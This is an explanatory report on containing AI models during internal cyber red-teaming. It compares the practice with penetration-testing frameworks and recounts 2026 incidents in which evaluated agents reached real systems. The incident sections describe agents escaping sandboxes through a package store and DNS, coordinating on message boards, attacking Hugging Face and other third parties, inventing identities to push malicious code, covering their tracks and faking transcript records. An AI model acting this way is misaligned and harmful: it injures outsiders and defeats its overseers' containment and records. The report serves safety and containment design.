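# Security standards for internal red-teaming of AI models, compared with software security frameworks

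## What internal red-teaming is and which security standards it is compared with

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary or by drawing out its worst behaviour. AI developers red-team their own models, mostly before release, and internal red-teaming is the part they do in-house. Some of the riskiest internal red-teaming involves agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through tools over many steps. To learn whether a model could break into a computer network, a developer gives it a computer and a target, tells it to attack, and records how far it gets.

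The developer therefore has to build a place where a real attack can happen and make sure the attack stays there. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under evaluation got past the controls that separated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Software security has worked for decades on a closely related problem, which is how to let someone attack a system on purpose while limiting the damage. AI developers can compare their own precautions with its testing guides, catalogues of controls and audit schemes.

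### Two activities under one name

The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games in which American "blue teams" fought simulated enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity borrowed it for exercises in which skilled attackers try to break into a particular network, and AI testers borrowed it from cybersecurity, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or cybersecurity background, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

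The term "red-teaming" has come to cover two different activities. In one, people test a model's defences by attacking it to make it misbehave. Microsoft staff did this to more than 100 of the company's products, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the work as emulating real attacks on complete systems. A CSET survey of red-teaming tools gives a typical case, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message to an office assistant that can read and send email. The testers check whether the assistant obeys and sends company data to the attacker.

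In the other activity, testers have a model attack something else to measure its abilities. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025), a review of research on automated attacks, treats this as a separate sense of "AI red teaming". The testers try to get the model to perform as well as it can rather than trick it. Specialists also call this capability elicitation, but CSET's workshop account notes that people often use that term and "red-teaming" interchangeably. Even then, the two activities remain distinct in practice. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* made a similar distinction between evaluations that assess what a system can do and those that look for problematic behaviour.

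When people attack a model, each successful attack reveals a fault in it. But when a model is told to attack a target, a high score means it followed its instructions well, and the developer's concern is who else might give it the same instructions. A single run can produce both kinds of finding if a model told to attack one machine goes on to attack another. Most of the security problem comes from models set to attack, because they have working tools and orders to use them.

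### How a test with tools runs

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends settling four things before writing any test tasks: which decision the result will inform, who might cause harm and in what situation, which abilities that person would need from the model, and at what level those abilities become dangerous. In the paper's worked example, the attacker is a software developer who works at a piece of critical infrastructure and has no security training. Because this person already knows the site, the model's ability to research the target from outside hardly matters. The important ability is lateral movement, which means getting from one machine in a network to other, more important ones. The model might be considered dangerous once it can do this without standard security software detecting it.

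Many cyber tasks copy the format of capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), public contests in which teams solve security puzzles in areas such as cryptography or reverse-engineering. Each puzzle hides a piece of text, the flag, which a team submits to prove that it has solved the puzzle. Gekker and colleagues describe a simple version for models, in which the model receives code that contains a vulnerability, exploits it to get hidden information, and submits that information to complete the task. A cyber range is a larger, simulated network of several machines, built for practising attack and defence, where an attacker has to chain many steps together to reach the goal. It tests whether a model can carry out an intrusion by combining skills that CTF challenges test one at a time.

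A harness is the software that feeds a model its task, passes on its tool calls and records what it does. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), uses the word a little more broadly, for all the engineering around a model that handles planning, tool use, output checking and coordination between agents. According to ASD, benchmark results indicate that a well-built harness can matter as much as the model inside it, and that a mid-tier model in a good harness can match a top-tier one. A test score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and a developer cannot assume that a weaker model needs weaker containment.

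Tool access is a model's ability to run code, browse, call services or change files. A language model on its own only writes text, so the harness carries out its requests. The harness first sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model's reply may include a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a certain command. The harness runs the command in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to confine the code a model runs) and sends the output back as the model's next input. The model can then make another request. In a CTF challenge, the model might first list the files on the machine, later open the vulnerable program, and then try things out until it finds the flag. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, steps or money.

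That loop has no check on whether an action is a good idea. What a model can do in a test depends on what the harness will execute, on which machine, and with what network connection and passwords within reach. The boundary of the test is therefore the whole test environment: the sandbox, harness, network, supporting services, credentials and logs. Testers remain responsible for this environment even when they use a ready-made harness. CSET's survey uses Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as its example of a flexible evaluation harness. Inspect offers one interface to many kinds of AI system, but the team has to supply the test data and write the code for any custom evaluation.

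Scoring a CTF challenge is easy because a program can compare the submitted flag with the correct one. Open-ended tasks need a judge, which is often another AI. CSET's survey covered 18 tools that can run tests directly against a model. More than half offered AI scorers, none had explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and the documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI scores were. Even in a CTF challenge, a correct flag confirms only that the model obtained it, so the log of the run is needed to distinguish a model that solved the challenge from one that found the answer in a stray file.

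Internet access makes it harder to test whether a model can discover new vulnerabilities, as Gekker and colleagues explain. If the task was in the training data, the model may answer from memory. If it was not, a model with internet access may look the vulnerability up. If the testers cut the connection, the test no longer resembles real life, because real attackers have the internet. Testers can therefore have scientific reasons to leave a test online. According to OpenAI, AISI deliberately left internet access on when it ran OpenAI models on its cyber ranges, so that the agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Leaving access on is also the choice that removes the most protection.

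### Why developers turn safeguards off

Released models are usually trained to refuse certain requests to prevent misuse, and separate programs called classifiers may screen their inputs and outputs. Safeguards-off testing reduces these refusals or filters to measure the most a model can do. AISI disabled the cyber classifiers for its range tests, and OpenAI said the models in the July 2026 incident had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes".

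Developers test models without safeguards mainly because a model that refuses every hacking task scores zero, just like a model that can't hack. They need to tell the two apart because they use the results to decide on safeguards, so testing with safeguards already on would be circular. According to NPR, developers who find that a model is very capable at hacking or biology may then add protections, such as having it decline certain tasks for the general public.

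Safeguards also fail when users find ways to talk models past them. The problem is worse with openly released models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers have full access to these models and that developers cannot fix a vulnerability after release. A developer who knows only how a model behaves with safeguards does not know what could happen if they fail. CSET adds that when an exercise is meant to test the guardrails, testers should perhaps always include a version of the model without them, because only the comparison shows how much the guardrails contribute.

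These are good reasons to test a model with its safeguards off, and its maximum ability seems hard to estimate any other way. But a developer may not be able to weaken a model's refusals to attack the assigned target without also weakening its refusals to attack other systems. Testing this way removes a layer of protection while the model has attack tools and a reason to use them, so the test environment has to make up for that loss.

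### The established frameworks

Two of the documents that security professionals use are guides to testing. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication (SP) 800-115, explains how an organisation should plan, carry out and follow up technical security tests. It is written for federal agencies, though anyone may use it. It defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features, and divides it into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers return from attack to discovery each time they gain new access. *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, developed by industry practitioners, covers similar material in seven sections, from the first conversations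 with the client to the final report.

Two more schemes govern tests on the live systems of financial firms. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) provides a standard for "realistic intelligence-led red team tests on live production systems", in which testers copy the methods of the criminals or states most likely to attack that firm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant institutions to undergo threat-led tests at least every three years, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains. CBEST, the British equivalent, dates from 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes it as a regulator-led assessment for which the firm hires accredited companies to gather the intelligence and carry out the attack.

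The remaining frameworks cover an organisation's wider security practices. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, from access rules to incident response, that US federal agencies use to protect their systems. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard that sets requirements for how an organisation identifies its information security risks and how it chooses and reviews controls. Outside auditors can certify compliance. The NIST Secure Software Development Framework covers software development, including how producers protect their code from tampering and respond when someone finds a flaw. SOC 2 is a type of audit report in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

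A certificate or audit report covers a stated scope, and the organisation has a large say in what it includes. An AI company could hold ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a clean SOC 2 report for its customer-facing service while its evaluation sandboxes are outside the scope of both.

AI red-teaming and cyber red-teaming have so far had little to do with each other. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a penetration tester and a client agree on what the test may touch. Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming and adopting its formal rules, disclosure procedures and tools. Others argue that AI is fundamentally different from ordinary software and that security practices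 would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not care whether a weakness is an "AI problem" or a "software problem". This reply is convincing when people attack an AI product, but much less so when the model is the attacker, because existing security rules rest on an assumption about the attacker that no longer holds.

### The trusted tester

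Scarfone and colleagues warn that penetration testing may damage systems or put them out of action, and that even experienced testers cannot remove this risk entirely. The ECB lists crashes, damage to critical systems and the loss or disclosure of data among the possible results of a TIBER-EU test. Organisations accept this risk largely because of who does the testing. Scarfone and colleagues advise them to vet testers, with background checks where necessary, and to ask outside firms to accept responsibility for damage. The ECB calls its own requirements for testers "deliberately stringent". DORA, as reproduced in Cyberday's *Article 27*, legally requires financial firms to use only testers of the highest suitability and reputability, who hold a certification or follow a formal code of conduct, and who carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

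None of this has an equivalent for a language model. A penetration tester is an accountable human who works on someone else's system with the owner's permission and could lose their career over misconduct. In a capability test, the model is both the tester and the system being tested. It cannot sign a contract or take out insurance, and the developer is running the test partly because nobody yet knows how it will behave. An instruction to stay inside the range is worth having, but the developer is also testing whether the model will follow it. Scarfone and colleagues note that a penetration test can stop at the point where one more action would cause damage, but this relies on a person who recognises that point and wants to stop there.

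A TIBER-EU test uses a trusted attacker against a real bank, whereas a model evaluation uses an untrusted attacker against a simulated target, and its safety depends on containment.

The insider threat is the one category in security that comes close. Penetration testers sometimes start inside a client's network with an ordinary employee's access and play a malicious colleague. A model under test also starts on the inside, on its developer's own machines, but it may be a real threat rather than a tester playing one. Sinha and colleagues drew this parallel in 2025 for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, and added that such systems appeared to pose very little risk at the time. The events of July 2026 have made that estimate out of date.

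A model can be untrustworthy without being malicious. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal beyond the task itself. That is reassuring about the models' motives but less so about containment, since a capable attacker that is too intent on its task can do as much damage to a third party as a hostile one.

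Security tests and model evaluations also differ in who needs to be kept unaware of the test. In a TIBER-EU test, only a small control team at the bank knows what is happening, so that the defenders react as they would to a real attack. In a model evaluation, the attacker is the model, and its behaviour may change if it realises it is being tested. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about this, and the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. Written limits are the usual way to bind a human tester, but they also give a model a strong hint that it is being tested.

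## The 2026 tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google attacked real organisations during testing. The earliest known case was in January. Most of the models were working on a hacking exercise and continued outside the simulated target.

The cases differ in which protection failed. OpenAI had a barrier between its models and the internet, and the models got out through flaws in a service that OpenAI ran behind it. Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for several AI developers, left tests online that its customers believed were offline. AISI left its tests online on purpose. Only OpenAI's models escaped, in the sense of getting past an existing boundary. Checking the connection before the test would probably have caught Irregular's mistake, but it would not have found an unknown flaw in OpenAI's software, and AISI already knew that its connection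 was open.

### OpenAI: a flawed service behind the barrier

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes a research environment that gave each run its own container, a lightweight kind of sandbox. The containers in the July tests had no direct internet connection. Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from a package store it hosted, a commercial product called Artifactory. The store could send requests to the internet.

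The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to write a working attack on a program with a known vulnerability. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. OpenAI concludes that the unsolved tasks were a major reason agents started probing their surroundings.

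The trouble began two months earlier, in training runs. On 8 May an agent that could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to access the internet through Artifactory and failed. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get online, and an internal team saw some of this activity at about that time.

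On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store, and on 4 July their traffic caused it to fail. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the vulnerable parts and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. A day later, agents got online again through a previously unknown flaw.

On 10 July one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process users' datasets, and took full control of at least one server. They also collected production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause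 investigations*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its models were probably responsible.

Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents used a stranger's account at an unnamed storage company to hold stolen credentials and attack code, and they broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and made changes that may have exposed some of it to internet traffic. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

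*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined it quickly, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was out of scope.

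OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents cheated by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the flags, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If so, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive, but removing the unsolvable tasks might have.

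OpenAI has since disclosed another case of an agent getting out through a supporting service. On 20 September, an agent in training that was trying to identify the author of a blog post reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found more agents that had reached outside services the same way. An indirect route out through a service that the environment is allowed to reach is called a transitive path.

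Two other OpenAI cases are harder to classify. On 11 May, agents began uploading malicious packages to RubyGems, a public store for Ruby code. They tried to steal users' credentials and ran their own code on the servers of a related documentation site, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, by Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey for Reuters. The flood of uploads forced RubyGems to stop accepting new users for several days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems "to access the internet" for what it called benign tasks, but its statement did not name the control that had failed.

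In the remaining case, which involved no hacking exercise, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health services portal without authorisation on 18 June while looking up public spending on medicines. It opened some private files, but Australian authorities said it had not reached anyone's personal data.

### Irregular: no barrier where the developers expected one

Irregular simulates companies and networks and tests developers' models on them before release. A job usually involves thousands of runs and must be finished in two or three days, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In one exercise, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name and checked that nobody was using it, but they missed a little-known real website with a matching address. The environment also had internet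 access, so a model searching for the company by name could find a real company.

Anthropic discovered the problem first. It began searching its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs, all in exercises conducted with Irregular. In each case the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was false.

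Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and attacked the real company whose name matched the fictional target's. The model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it recognised that the company was real but continued.

In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to get further into that company's systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

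Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It revised that view in a longer assessment on 9 September, which also describes two faults in the models: reasoning biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and recklessness in pursuing the task (Anthropic, 2026).

The evidence came partly from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered clues. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behaviour unless they were unambiguous, in which case it stopped attacking. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The open internet connection therefore explains how the models reached real companies, but does not fully explain why they attacked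 them.

The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Other developers had used the same tests. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose address matched the fictional target's name, and had then found and used the credentials for operating the site. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had reached the internet during a test at Irregular and exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. According to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, press reports named the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the victim's internal systems. On 7 August, US senator Lisa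 Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question the company's containment and its process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards.

Google's case took longer to become public. In May its Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a capture-the-flag exercise at Irregular, and again the fictional company shared its name with a real one. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

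Irregular traces the matter to a single exercise and says that the later disclosures are not materially separate incidents. That fits the cases in which the company's name misled a model. But Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, and two of them did not involve a shared name, so the connection must have been open in more than one exercise.

The open connection also may not have been a plain mistake. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically ran with internet access, and Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical for realism. At least part of the failure was that two organisations had different ideas of how the tests should be set up.

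The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also seems to belong here. A threat brief from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, lists it as a model that exploited a sandbox misconfiguration to reach external resources. Frontier Security, not Moonshot, ran the test using AISI's Inspect framework and said it had not intentionally enabled internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. AISI called Frontier's claims inaccurate and pointed out that users are responsible for configuring the tool. Who was at fault remains disputed, but both sides' statements point to the configuration rather than to an escape. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so outsiders could already run it without any sandbox.

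### AISI: a connection left open on purpose

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models across the two, for a total of 122 runs, with internet access on and cyber classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs, took the other two in a single run.

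In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, meant for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

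GPT-5.6 Sol did less. It reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public and set up an internet-accessible server containing attack code. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect and several cases came close to causing harm. The caution of people outside AISI was the main reason the worst outcomes did not happen. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and none needed to, because the connection they were permitted to use already reached everything they attacked.

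AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it had not told them how they could use the internet. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

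### Why the case counts are incomplete

Most of the public information about these incidents comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong, and several of them spoke only after someone else had. Meta issued its statement on the same day as a press report. Google issued its statement about seven weeks after Irregular had notified the affected developers. An outside group, the Nightingale Collective, traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it. The same group revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Victims do not always notice an intrusion. Hugging Face did, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not. A developer that has not searched its records may also have had incidents it does not know about.

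The searches were also imperfect. Anthropic used AI agents to search transcripts for its July review because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, which brought the January incident to light. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. That is reassuring, but it depends on one model's judgement of what other Claude models did.

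OpenAI's review is continuing, and the company expects it to take months. It discovered the June intrusion in Australia only on 11 August. It has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems.

These figures don't give a reliable failure rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But Anthropic's total includes every run in which it believed Claude could have got online, and most of those runs may never have given the model a reason to try. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise with one victim, and the January incident was not among the 141,006 runs.

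AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is about 8%, which is hundreds of times higher. It comes from a hard task with an open connection and, in some runs, a faulty prompt. The runs also affected each other, because later agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. OpenAI's 700 attackers influenced each other too, and many joined after reading messages from the others. None of these figures is an estimate of how likely the next test is to go wrong. OpenAI attached a similar warning to six further reports of misbehaviour that it published on 16 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

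The victims in the separate disclosures cannot be added up, because the companies probably overlap. Irregular says that models from several developers attacked the same real website.

### The limits of METR's investigation

The OpenAI incident is the only one for which outsiders have published an investigation based on the raw records. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether the benchmark contributed. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the planned repairs, the message boards in training since May or the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's account is therefore the only one of why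 the barrier failed.

Wijk and colleagues disclose other constraints. They had six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, up from the two days originally planned. They could not query the main model and had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they worked from what OpenAI gave them, mainly about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators state that they know of no unmarked redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

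The transcripts also had gaps. The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimate from the results that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained records that the agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but they cannot exclude subtler ones.

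There was far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They found no case of it lying to them but are not confident that they would have noticed. They say they could not have investigated on this scale in the time they had without AI help.

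Critics blame OpenAI for the restrictions more than they blame the investigators. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a *New York Times* story reprinted in the Indian Express, reports that OpenAI dictated the investigation's terms and narrowed its scope. The *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the paper that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure is probably more informative about how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing it.

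Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly of OpenAI, pointed out that nuclear and aviation companies also have intellectual property to protect and still let outside assessors in. OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers, supported publication, and would use what it had learned to improve its support for future investigations.

The criticism of the scope seems right, and Wijk and colleagues' own list of exclusions supports it. It weakens their message board figures less, since they could check those against two separate sets of records. They could also revise their findings because OpenAI twice invited them back. Cotra told the *New York Times* that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

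Anthropic's later agreement with METR is wider. It initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may also share confidential information with the investigators.

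## Deciding how much protection a test needs

AI developers run far too many tests to give each one the strongest containment they have. Strong isolation takes money and staff time, and some of it makes a test less realistic. Security teams handle a similar problem by ranking systems by risk and spending the most on the riskiest. To do this for a model test, a developer has to know what the test could harm, estimate how likely the harm is, and choose controls to match.

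### What the test environment protects

Protecting outsiders comes first, because a developer can accept a risk to its own servers but has no right to accept one for people who never agreed to take part. The owner of a system in a penetration test has weighed the risk and signed a contract. Neither Hugging Face nor the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious Python package had done either.

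The developer's own systems are the nearest target. In July 2026 AISI described an exercise in which AI agents attacked a separate copy of its research platform that held no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to get past permission limits, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. A model that broke out of a sandbox could go after the same things. A model can also learn a lot without breaking out. In April 2026 AISI reported that the open-source agent OpenClaw, running in a sandbox on its platform, had identified AISI by name, inferred one human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite countermeasures.

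Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. An agent normally has no direct route to its own weights. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, explains that Inspect keeps the running model apart from the environment where its tool calls take effect, and sends commands in from outside. An agent would probably have to take over some of the developer's infrastructure to reach the weights. This is no longer a remote possibility, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over part of the company's infrastructure on 19 July. The weights of an openly released model such as Kimi K3 don't need to be protected in this way.

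The test answers include the flags, reference solutions and scoring program. An agent that finds them gets a score it did not earn. If they spread online, later models may learn them in training, which permanently ruins the task. On METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, testers can cut the network connection of any service that holds a scorer or a hidden test set.

Testers can easily forget to protect the validity of their results because nobody gets hurt when it fails, but the results are the reason for running the test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Mistakes in the test environment can also spoil a result. Later in the year, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a wrong router setting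 let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The internet was off, so the mistake put no outsider at risk, but the runs cannot show whether the models could have got in from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test both starting positions next time.

Protecting outsiders can conflict with keeping a test valid. AISI left its connection open in July to keep the test realistic, which put outsiders at risk. Protecting outsiders should take priority, because a tester can report lost realism as a caveat, as AISI did with the router, but cannot undo an attack on someone else's systems.

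### What makes one test riskier than another

A test's risk depends mostly on the model's ability, the tools it has, the safeguards the testers have removed, and the number of runs.

A model's tools limit the damage it can do. A model that can only write text cannot break into a server by itself, however capable it is. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) argues that the evaluation environment is part of the security boundary and recommends listing every tool, credential and outbound network path before a run. The list has to cover what each tool can reach as well as its purpose, as OpenAI's package store showed.

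Developers already grade their models' cyber ability, mainly to choose safeguards against misuse. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, finds that most of their thresholds are based on whether a model can significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or whether it can carry out a whole attack with no human involved. The second ability matters far more for containment, because a model that can attack a company alone can also attack the company testing it. A model that can only help novices carry out attacks may pose no danger inside a sandbox.

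This grading is partly circular, since the protection depends on an ability the test is meant to measure. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using the computing power used in training as a first signal, then comparing the new model with a known one on benchmarks. A developer could do the same for containment, and assume that a new model is at least as capable as its best predecessor until well-contained tests show otherwise. Low scores are less reliable than high ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, yet it was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face.

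Removing safeguards makes a model more likely to try something harmful. How it behaves without them also varies, and newer models are not always better behaved. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people go on to use.)

The number of runs matters because small chances add up. If each run has a chance *p* of reaching a real system, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose *p* is one in 10,000, the upper limit Irregular gave for incidents in its advanced simulations. Ten runs then carry a risk of about 0.1%, and 3,000 runs carry about 26%. The formula assumes that runs do not affect each other, which was not true at OpenAI or AISI. Longer runs also carry more risk. AISI found that raising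 the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

The four factors work more like a product than a sum, because having no tools brings the risk of a break-in close to zero whatever the other factors are. Adding up separate scores would wrongly give a high total to a text-only test of a very able model with its safeguards off, even though the model could not act on any system.

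### Matching the isolation to the test

AISI published its toolkit with a protocol for choosing a sandbox. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to or damaging the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls what the model can contact, including the internet. In general, a more capable model or a higher-stakes evaluation needs a more secure sandbox.

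Separate axes are useful because a test can be tightly restricted on one and unrestricted on another. In AISI's July incident, virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems) separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the network was open. A single grade for the whole environment could easily have hidden that weakness.

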